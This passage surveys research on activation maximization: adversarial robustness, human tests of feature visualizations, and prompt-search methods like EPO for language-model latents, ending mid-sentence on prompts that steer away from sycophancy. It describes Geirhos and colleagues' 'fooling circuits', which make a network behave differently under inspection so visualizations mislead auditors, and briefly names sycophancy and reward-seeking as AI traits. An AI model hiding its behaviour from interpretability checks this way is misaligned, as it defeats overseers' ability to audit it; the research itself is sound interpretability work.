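| Limit on each value | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
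| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

These results are from 2018, and later networks have improved on them. Robust training reduced accuracy more on harder data. The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was only 45% accurate. Training against very small changes is a possible compromise. *MAGIC* used a classifier trained this way, which stayed highly accurate and could still generate images.

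Tsipras and colleagues also proved that making a classifier robust sometimes unavoidably lowers its ordinary accuracy. In their example, one feature gives the right answer 95% of the time, and many others are each only slightly better than chance. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. Their mean then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points the right way about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the mean, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. In this setting, no classifier that is 99% accurate without the attack can exceed 19% under it. The tradeoff may be less severe for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem where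 perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are compatible, but only adversarial training finds a classifier with both.

The protection also depends on the changes used in training. A network trained against small pixel changes has no guarantee against rotations, warping or larger pixel changes, and Hein and colleagues' network became overconfident again when they scaled up its inputs. The recognizable images at 40 times the training limit show that the benefits can extend much further than the guarantee. But those images came from local searches with a fixed budget, so they don't establish that the highest-scoring possible input would be recognizable.

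### Whether the remaining errors can be trained away

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis asks whether this progress is good news for AI alignment. He worries that a function that correctly judges whether an action is good on virtually all natural inputs is still unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones. He revisits a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably work against adversarial changes, given a large enough network and enough data.

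Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained robust classifiers and then searched for image changes of ℓ2 size up to 30 that would alter the classifiers' answers (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130). The changes also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Some of the changes that still fooled the classifiers therefore fooled people too, which suggests that the classifiers had come to rely on features similar to those people use.

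A reply to the essay expresses doubt that the method would transfer to the problem Davis cares about. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for every changed input. With photographs, both are easy to get, because a dog with slightly different pixels is still a dog. If the adversary is a superintelligence optimizing the world, it may be able to change anything, and no simple measure of distance guarantees that two similar situations are equally good. Asking people to label each new situation would be slow and expensive. Gaziv and colleagues' result also counts against the method here, since it shows that well-chosen changes can mislead the people who supply the labels.

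This reply identifies a gap, because the adversarial training objective can't be written down without y and the limits on δ. Specifying both may still not be enough. Another commenter mentions KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by playing against itself. The rules of Go define every permitted move and determine who has won, yet KataGo is still vulnerable to adversarial opponents. Self-play left exploitable errors even with perfect labels, though it is weaker than adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst possible opponent at every step.

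## Does the most exciting input show what a unit stands for?

Constraints, image generators and robust training all made optimized pictures easier to recognize, but a recognizable picture can still be a poor guide to what a unit represents. Erhan and colleagues wanted to see a unit's ideal example, but "ideal" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of ideal example

Take a classifier's "dumbbell" output. At least four images have some claim to be the ideal dumbbell.

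| Kind of image | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A typical member of the category | An ordinary dumbbell photograph, with some common details and some unusual ones |
| The likeliest input given the category | The single most probable dumbbell photograph, with every detail in its commonest form |
| The dataset example with the highest score | Whichever existing photograph excites the output most, perhaps a full rack of dumbbells |
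| The input with the highest score of all | Whatever arrangement of pixels excites the output most, whether or not it looks like anything |

The most likely photograph differs from a typical one when an image has many details. Suppose a dumbbell photograph has 100 independent details, such as the colour of the weights and the angle of the light, and each takes its most common form 60% of the time. The most likely photograph has all 100 details in their most common form, while a typical photograph has about 60. The chance of a photograph having all 100 is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²³.

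Maximizing a classifier's score doesn't find the likeliest photograph either. By Bayes' rule,

p(dumbbell | x) = p(x | dumbbell) p(dumbbell) / p(x)

The probability on the left can be high for an image that almost never occurs, as long as the image is even rarer among photographs of other things. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a dumbbell. An ordinary image with a probability of 10⁻⁴ among dumbbell photographs and 10⁻⁷ among the rest gets a score of about 50%. A strange image with probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²⁶ gets 99.9%. The classifier is correct to score the strange image higher, even though it is 10¹⁶ times rarer among dumbbell photographs.

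So an odd-looking maximum doesn't prove that a network learned the category badly, but fooling images are still errors. If static is no more common among dumbbell photographs than among others, a flawless classifier shown static would leave its probability of "dumbbell" at 0.1%.

Real networks also separate typical images from optimized ones. Görgün and colleagues took photographs of five dog breeds and pictures optimized for the same breeds, and made a two-dimensional map of the activity they produced in a layer near the network's output. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Pictures made with the Fourier method were all at a single point far from any photograph, while those made with VITAL, which optimizes pictures to produce activity like that of real images, were in the middle of the right clusters. VITAL's success is unsurprising because it optimizes for this similarity, and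 two-dimensional maps distort distances. Still, the Fourier method had five different targets and produced pictures that the network represented almost identically.

### Dumbbells with arms

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes optimizing images for a classifier's "dumbbell" output. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the person lifting it. The search also constrained neighbouring pixels to be correlated, but that constraint can't produce arms, so the arms must have come from the network.

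According to *Feature Visualization*, optimization is useful because it separates what causes a unit's activity from what often just accompanies the cause. The dumbbell pictures are consistent with this but also show its limits. If arms appear in 30% of dumbbell photographs and 1% of others, seeing an arm multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 30. Arms therefore help a classifier predict the label, and once it relies on them, they do cause the unit's activity. The picture then correctly shows what raises the score but misrepresents what a dumbbell is.

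The labels didn't indicate which part of a photograph the word referred to. A photograph of someone lifting a dumbbell had the same label as one of a dumbbell on the floor. If every training photograph had included an arm, even a perfect score on new photographs of the same kind couldn't have shown whether the unit stood for the dumbbell, the arm or the combination.

Optimized pictures don't always mix things up like this. In *Probing the Probes*, the exaggerated features in pictures optimized for a concept were consistent with the real images that best matched the concept's direction.

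### A unit without a single concept

Some units don't stand for any one thing. Unit 55 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet responds to cats, foxes and cars, all of which Olah and colleagues revealed with a method for producing varied pictures. Such a unit has no single category, so there is no typical member or likeliest input to find. It still has a highest-scoring input, but that input may show only one of the three subjects, and a viewer who sees only a cat would reasonably conclude that the unit detects cats.

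Variety alone doesn't prove that a unit is mixed. Olah and colleagues found another unit that responds to several kinds of ball, which look different but clearly belong together. A person has to judge whether a set of pictures shows one varied concept or several unrelated ones. Optimizing the pictures to differ from one another can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

Choosing other directions in the network's activity doesn't automatically help. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than individual units did. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find better directions, and whether they succeed is still in dispute. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested SAEs trained on image networks with a method borrowed from language models:

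1. Find the ten images that most excite a latent, and have a captioning model describe each patch of each image.
2. Give a language model the captions and activity levels for five of the images, and ask it what the latent responds to.
3. Give a language model that explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in every patch.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

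Chiaburu and colleagues checked the resulting score against people's judgements in a user study. Across their SAEs, the score did not correlate with the usual measures of quality, such as how few latents are active at once, and those measures did not correlate with one another. They argue that sparse, nearly perpendicular directions may be necessary for features that people can understand, but are not sufficient. An SAE can therefore do well on its training objective and still contain latents as mixed as unit 55.

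### Can people predict a unit's behaviour from the pictures?

If optimized pictures show what a unit responds to, they should help people predict its response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw two photographs, one that excited a chosen channel very strongly and one that excited it very weakly, and had to pick the one that excited it more. They were also shown nine reference images that excited the channel strongly and nine that excited it weakly. These were either optimized pictures made by the method of Olah and colleagues or real photographs.

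Photographs helped participants more, which was a surprise because they had been intended only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. People with experience of image networks did no better than beginners. Channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as especially interpretable gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

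One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is a fair defence, but it limits what the test can establish, because an optimized picture could accurately show what activates the unit most and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

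A second experiment tested the claim that optimized pictures are especially good at showing what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different region. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are visible.

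| Task | People | No reference images | Optimized pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two photographs, first experiment | 10 | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choosing between two photographs, second experiment | 23 | – | 72% | 91% |
| Choosing between two covered copies | 323 online participants across all conditions | 60% | About 67% | 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50% in each task. On the covered copies, optimized pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Combining the two didn't help further, and neither did blurring all but the most important patch of the photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63% without any knowledge of the unit. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so a lack of effort is unlikely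 to explain the results.

Fel and colleagues tested 174 people on a similar task. MACO's pictures helped people more than Fourier pictures did, and the Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage over no pictures at all. The weak results therefore depend partly on the visualization method.

The largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested whether newer networks are easier to interpret. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and photographs helped people more than optimized pictures did for all nine. Adversarial training made the optimized pictures of a ResNet-50 significantly more helpful, consistent with the clearer pictures that robust classifiers produce, but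 photographs still helped far more.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using somewhat less extreme photographs instead of those that excited a unit most and least. Accuracy with optimized pictures fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Activity levels tapered off smoothly, so they found no sign that the milder photographs excited the units in a different way. Both kinds of reference image seem mainly to help people recognize other extreme cases.

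All these experiments used pictures from constrained searches, so even results well above chance say little about unconstrained maxima.

### Maxima that have nothing to do with ordinary behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks in which optimized pictures are unrelated to normal behaviour. One of their methods is a small "fooling circuit". Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of an optimization. In simplified form, with k a very large number, the circuit computes

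B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During a search, E is 0, so C is zero and A behaves like the doughnut unit. A visualization of A will therefore show a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs. The two kinds of input are easy to distinguish because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time.

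Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to shuffle the pictures for GoogLeNet's entire output layer. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small variation made the units' pictures show the Mona Lisa.

Their other method needs no classifier. They added a component to each unit in a layer of a ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that photographs did not activate it. Optimized images usually excite units far more strongly than photographs do, so a search crosses the threshold and then maximizes the added component instead of the original unit. The search produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

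These tricks require access to the network's weights, so they matter most if a company wants to mislead an outside auditor. They also show that a unit's responses to photographs, however thoroughly measured, don't determine which input excites it most.

To test whether ordinary training could produce a similar separation, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether an unmodified GoogLeNet processes pictures optimized for a class in the same way as photographs. If a picture optimized for "cat" works by containing cat features, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. For each layer, they compared the ranking of unit activity for the two kinds of image and put the result on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class.

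The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimized image of a cat was roughly as different from photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the optimized images don't explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because low similarity in the early layers may reflect the optimized picture's unusual colours and textures. A line drawing of a cat might also activate those layers differently from a photograph without being a bad picture of a cat. The low similarity in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because units there are supposed to detect parts of objects. The check covers one network, one visualization method and only class outputs, but it is good evidence that optimized pictures often reach a high score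 through different intermediate activations from those that photographs produce.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a function's extremes alone can predict its other values. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit f its highest and lowest activity, and what those two values are. For any new input, a guess halfway between the two values is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error. This is because for every such function, another function in the same class has the same extremes but differs enough that the method must do badly on at least one of them.

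A one-dimensional example shows why. On inputs from 0 to 1, the functions x and x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.9, the first function is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003, so knowing a function's extremes isn't enough to tell whether its value at another input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What is known about the function | Can its extremes guarantee a useful prediction? |
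|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is small, and then only whether the output is nearer the top or the bottom |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input, or a constant | Yes |

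The negative result for several inputs is surprising, because the best input for a linear unit can be a picture of the unit's own weights. But if each input must lie between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both peak at (1, 1) and are lowest at (0, 0), even though at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. With limits on individual pixels, the best input shows only the sign of each weight. With a limit on the image's overall size, it would also show the weights' relative sizes, so this row of the table depends on how the search is constrained. The negative result for neural networks in general can't be avoided so easily.

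The theorem concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with people's 82% accuracy. Trained networks may usually behave more simply than the worst case allows. But confidence that a maximum reflects ordinary behaviour has to come from knowledge beyond the picture itself, such as how the network responds to real images.

### Exaggerated stimuli in animals and people

Animal behaviour suggests that unnatural maxima also occur outside artificial networks. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to ask for food. Chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. The chicks' response evolved around real bills, and a preference for banded rods did no harm because chicks did not encounter them in nature.

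Researchers have since searched for the images that most excite single neurons or small groups of neurons. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons* (2019), Ponce and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys while an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the codes fed to an image generator. The evolved images often made neurons fire more than any of the natural images tested. Some contained shapes like parts of faces or bodies, but few looked like photographs. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial network as a model of a monkey's visual system and designed images to drive particular sites in the cortex. The images looked like abstract textures, but many sites responded to them more strongly than they had to any natural image.

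In all three cases, the strongest stimulus found was unnatural. But the gull's rod and the face-like shapes exaggerate features that an observer can connect with real objects, so they are more like the dumbbells with arms than like static. The search methods may partly explain this. Ponce and colleagues could try only as many images as a monkey would look at, and their generator tended to produce smooth, object-like shapes. Nobody can run backpropagation through a living brain, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a neuron also has noise-like maxima that a stronger search would find.

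Image changes designed to fool machines also affect people slightly. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), a talk, describes experiments in which participants saw two images, neither showing a cat, and had to choose the more cat-like one. The researchers had altered one image to make a group of vision networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. With a perturbation size of 2, which conventionally means two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel, the changes biased people's choices by about 2 to 3%. Larger changes had a stronger effect, which fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that much larger changes could alter people's answers.

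Sohl-Dickstein takes the result as a reason to worry about stimuli optimized to manipulate people. The result suggests that human vision shares some of the sensitivities that adversarial examples exploit. But it shows only a small bias in people's forced choices, whereas the same kind of change can make a classifier confidently mistake a bear for a truck. Exaggerated maxima are not unique to artificial networks, but we don't yet know whether brains also respond strongly to patterns that look like static.

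## Searching for the text that most excites a language-model feature

Activation maximization took years longer to work on language models than on image classifiers. The objective is the same, but the usual method relies on small changes to the input, and text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers now have search methods that get around this. Much of the text they find is gibberish, but unlike the static that image optimization can produce, it often contains words that fit the feature.

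### Why a gradient can only suggest words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

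The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so a researcher could run the usual optimization loop on them. But the loop tends to end at points that don't match any token's embedding, and replacing them with the nearest real tokens can lose most of the feature's activity.

What the gradient can do is estimate the effect of replacing one token with another. If g is the gradient of the unit's activity f with respect to the embedding at some position, then

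f(new) − f(old) ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the two tokens' embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, g were (0.5, −0.2), the current token were at (1, 0) and a candidate at (3, 1). The estimated change would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. One run of backpropagation gives such an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

The estimate assumes that the feature's activity changes linearly from one token to the other. That is reasonable when a pixel changes by one brightness level, but much less so when one token replaces another. Researchers therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on replacements from the list to measure their actual effect.

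### The failure on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler tried to keep the search continuous for as long as possible. Working on BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, they made the input at each position a weighted mixture of tokens. The weights were softmax(scores/T), where T is called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 52% and 48% at T = 10, 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 99.995% and 0.005% at T = 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature, which allows tokens to blend freely. As the temperature falls, the mixture at each position is forced toward a single token.

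This approach had worked moderately well on smaller models. With BERT, each search started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that most excited the chosen neuron, so the neuron's activity should have been at least as high at the end as at the start. One run raised the activity from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while turning the sentence into gibberish, but the search could not reliably return even to its starting activity.

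Bäuerle and Wexler then limited the search to changing a single word, which let them check every alternative. In one sentence, "hands" excited the neuron more than any other word. The mixture gave "hands" a very low weight early on, and the search ended up choosing among fragments such as "gas" and "pile", none of which excited the neuron much. In another sentence, "for" strongly excited the neuron, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. A search that follows slopes will rarely find a peak like that, because the activity at nearby points does not rise toward it.

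The same technique reconstructed sentences fairly well from the activity of a whole layer, especially an early one. So the method had no basic flaw, and it more likely did poorly on single neurons because they are hard targets.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, got much better results by never leaving real tokens. They started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that repeatedly shortlists replacements by gradient, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. Used by itself to excite a feature, GCG produces gibberish, so they added a fluency penalty:

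L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H_i

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, and H_i is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. The average of the H_i is the prompt's cross-entropy, and the exponential of the cross-entropy is the perplexity. A perplexity of 40 means the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 40 equally likely ones. The penalty makes the language model a prior over text, just as an image model is the prior in the reweighted prior.

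Passages of real text 12 tokens long had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40), with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues count a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as normal.

The best penalty strength varies from feature to feature. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), avoids having to choose by running eight strengths at once, from λ = 0.1 to λ = 10:

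1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of L_λ to shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, replace one token in each copy with one from the shortlist, and run the model on all 256 copies.
4. For each of the eight penalty strengths, keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
5. Every 30 rounds, pick a penalty strength at random, keep only the best prompt for it and rebuild the population from that prompt. This helps the search escape from local peaks.

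After 300 rounds, the population runs from fairly fluent prompts that excite the feature moderately to strange ones that excite it a lot.

In one test, Thompson and colleagues targeted an output of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. They searched for prompts that made "dog" the most likely next word, scoring each prompt by the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. They banned prompts containing "dog" because otherwise the search often just repeats the word.

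| Lead of "dog" over its nearest rival | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" |
| 0.97 | 91 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" |
| 3.24 | 208 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | "canine reading", then fragments of words and code, then "The" |

Most of the gain came before the large rise in perplexity. A lead of 0.97 makes "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as its nearest rival, and a lead of 3.24 makes it about 26 times as likely, with perplexity still in the normal range. Raising the lead to 4.62, which makes "dog" about 100 times as likely, multiplied the perplexity by 90. The search had damaged the text by then, but the text was still about dogs, since even the last prompt starts with "canine" and ends with a word that a noun can follow.

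For the target "AI", several of the best prompts ended in "an". This ending probably helps by ruling out every next word that starts with a consonant, whatever the text is about. Optimizing an image can similarly raise a class's probability by removing evidence for other classes.

### A neuron for examples

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at one neuron in layer 10, running the search on it 60 times. Almost every prompt they found with an activity above 5 contained a phrase about examples. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It also responded strongly to combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example" and "for EX'd example". The two strongest prompts, with activities of 10.16 and 10.13, both consisted of garbled text followed by an ordinary phrase about examples.

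The pile-ups resemble the repeated elements in the evolved fooling images. If the neuron responds to several phrases, a prompt that includes more of them scores higher, even though real text needs only one. The result exaggerates the concept, as the gull's banded rod did, but a reader can still recognize it.

This neuron was easier to interpret than some others, but even it responded to many unrelated things below an activity of 5. Another neuron, in layer 3, was unclear even at its highest activity, where the prompts featured list numbers, words for components and the word "depending". The activity of a neuron in layer 2 rose from 2.59 at a perplexity of 82 to 6.71 at a perplexity of about 157,000, where the final prompt was a string of fragments with no obvious theme apart from some legal vocabulary.

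The search was also unreliable. The highest activity it found for the "example" neuron in each of the 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran it only once might have missed the pattern.

EPO's gains over real text depended heavily on allowing unnatural text. Thompson and colleagues picked random directions in the model's activity and compared EPO's prompts with the best passages from 100 million tokens of text. EPO's prompts produced stronger activation when any prompt was allowed, but the real passages did slightly better when only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted. For the "example" neuron, however, EPO beat the best real passages even at ordinary levels of fluency.

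### What fluency costs

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) targeted sparse-autoencoder latents, which are more interesting than random directions or single neurons. Their benchmark includes 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the latents by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words excite them and whether they respond to one token or to a whole passage.

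They also tried to fix EPO's habit of getting stuck. Because EPO changes one token at a time, it struggles to reach a better prompt if the route there passes through worse ones. Both of their variants make larger jumps:

- EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for more natural versions, which then join the population.
- EPO-Inpainting stops every 15 rounds, freezes the quarter of the tokens that excite the latent most and some of the others at random, and has a second language model fill in the rest.

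The comparison counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Very low values often mean that a text repeats itself. The figures below are for the Gemma latents. An activity of 1 equals the highest activity recorded among dataset examples.

| Method | Share of latents where it beat the dataset examples | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.79 |
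| GCG | 69% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o, with the dataset examples and a description | 17% | 0.45 |

GPT-4o wrote fluent text that barely excited the latents. GCG excited them more, but only 124 of its 306 texts were within the fluency limits. EPO and its variants excited the latents most, and at least 85% of their texts were within the limits. Graham and colleagues still consider standard EPO not fluent enough for practical safety work, and they call for more fluent text than their own variants produce.

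The percentages are more trustworthy than the averages because one dataset example scored 35 times the recorded maximum, which should be impossible if both were measured the same way. The cross-entropy limit of 9 is also loose, because it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, far above the 400 or so that Thompson and colleagues treat as normal, though perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. Still, cross-entropy agreed closely with people's ratings of fluency, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over 80 texts.

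Some of the optimized texts corrected a mistaken reading of a latent. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responded mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO's methods excited it more with famous people from the past. The description of another misled GPT-4o, while EPO's prompts showed that the latent mostly responded to the number 1. These cases are similar to the image-network example in which a spoon excited a supposed dog-head detector.

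A second set of tasks involves changing one sentence of a short story to make a different word likely later on. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the aim was for economists to find the plan "rash". EPO inserted a nonsensical sentence mentioning shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. In 8 of 20 sampled stories, EPO put the target word into the sentence. GPT-4o, which was given the target word, scored better than EPO in 87.5% of stories and wrote more fluently. The score measured only the probability of a word, so a sentence could succeed without making the plan seem hasty.

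### When stronger activation meant clearer text

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested whether the fluency penalty is needed. It used 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and divided the activation each search reached by that of the strongest dataset example. A ratio above 1 means that the search found text that activates the latent more strongly than any example in the dataset.

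Among the tokens shortlisted using the gradient, those ranked near the bottom improved the prompt almost as often as those near the top, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Many tokens that would have helped also had poor gradient ranks. Runs from the same starting prompt often ended at different levels of feature activity, with a median spread equal to 20% of the best dataset example's activity.

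They designed ADAPT to address these weaknesses. It first builds prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, keeping the prompts that activate the latent most. It then alternates between replacing tokens using the gradient and replacing them with tokens the model predicts. It develops three separate groups of prompts in parallel so that variants of a single prompt don't crowd out the rest. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6%.

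Cardoso and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it to GCG at four strengths and running the search on 50 latents, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties lowered the activity the search reached. This result counts against an idea the researchers had considered, that a penalty might help the search by smoothing out local peaks.

They then tested whether the penalty makes the text easier to understand. Three people, one of them a co-author, rated prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For GCG without a penalty, ratings rose with the activation ratio (correlation 0.645). Prompts with a ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though the search did not favor fluent text. Adding a penalty of λ = 1 made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT, which used a penalty that grew late in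 the search, produced prompts with clearly better ratings than either version of GCG.

EPO easily beat the dataset examples in ContextBench but was among the weakest methods here. The two studies used different latents and ran EPO under different conditions. Graham and colleagues ran it three times per latent for 150 rounds on 36-token texts, and counted the highest activity at any token. Cardoso and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds on prompts of 8 to 15 tokens, and counted the activity at the last token only. Running fewer rounds and counting only one token should make a search do worse, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

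### Does this contradict the image results?

ADAPT's results appear to conflict with the work on images. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximizing activation recovers meaningful patterns and does not merely exploit artifacts. But unrestrained image searches reached very high scores with static, and even when the search used an image generator, Nguyen and colleagues found no link between how strongly a unit responded and how recognizable its picture was.

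Part of the difference is probably real. Many sparse-autoencoder latents respond to a single word or a narrow topic. Once the search finds that word, the latent is highly active and a reader can see why. For an image classifier's "starfish" output, there is no single pattern to find, because thousands of textures and colours can each add a little to the score.

A search's changes are also easier to see in text than in images. The images that fooled classifiers relied on the combined effect of tiny changes to as many as 150,000 values. A ten-token prompt has only ten places to change, and each change inserts a whole token that a reader can see. This advantage should shrink as prompts get longer, but nobody has shown how fast.

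But the correlation comes mostly from searches that did not get very far. Most of the rated latents were difficult for GCG, and its prompts often excited them less than the best real text did. Cardoso and colleagues had to add ten latents with a ratio above 1 to study that case properly, and adding successes to a sample of mostly hard cases can itself strengthen a correlation. The result therefore shows that a search does better when it reaches a latent's normal peak than when it falls short, whereas extremal Goodhart concerns what happens well beyond that peak.

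The raters also saw the dataset examples and the researchers' explanation of each latent. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets will spot "magnetism" in a line of junk. Knowing the label helped people in the same way with the evolved fooling images. The rating scale partly allows for this, because raters were supposed to give a 3 to a pattern that was clear only with the explanation. Even so, agreement among the raters was only moderate.

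GCG's prompts also look more like optimized images than the correlation suggests. They mix languages, scripts, punctuation and broken words, with something relevant among them. Unrestrained image searches similarly produce a mixture of class features and noise. The meaningful part is much easier to find in text, at least for these latents at these levels of activity.

A better test would combine a stronger search with raters who had to guess what the latent responds to. ContextBench has the stronger search, which went well past the dataset examples, but its human raters judged only the fluency of story sentences, not whether the texts for the latents matched the latents' meaning. In Thompson and colleagues' work, the text for the "example" neuron stayed on topic at activations higher than real text produced, while the text for the neuron in layer 2 drifted into fragments. Neither neuron was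 a sparse-autoencoder latent, and two neurons are too few to show which outcome is typical.

### Searches aimed at value features

Some of ContextBench's latents relate to conduct or feeling, such as those for refusal and a joyful mood, but the study doesn't report on them separately. The closest work to a search on value features is *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026), which looks for prompts that move a model away from three unwanted traits: sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), hallucination and a preference for short-term reward.

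For each trait, they averaged the model's activity over examples that show the trait and subtracted the average over examples that don't. The difference is a direction, v. A second version builds v from the sparse-autoencoder latents whose activity differs most between the two sets. They then used EPO with eight-token prompts to maximize

f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖

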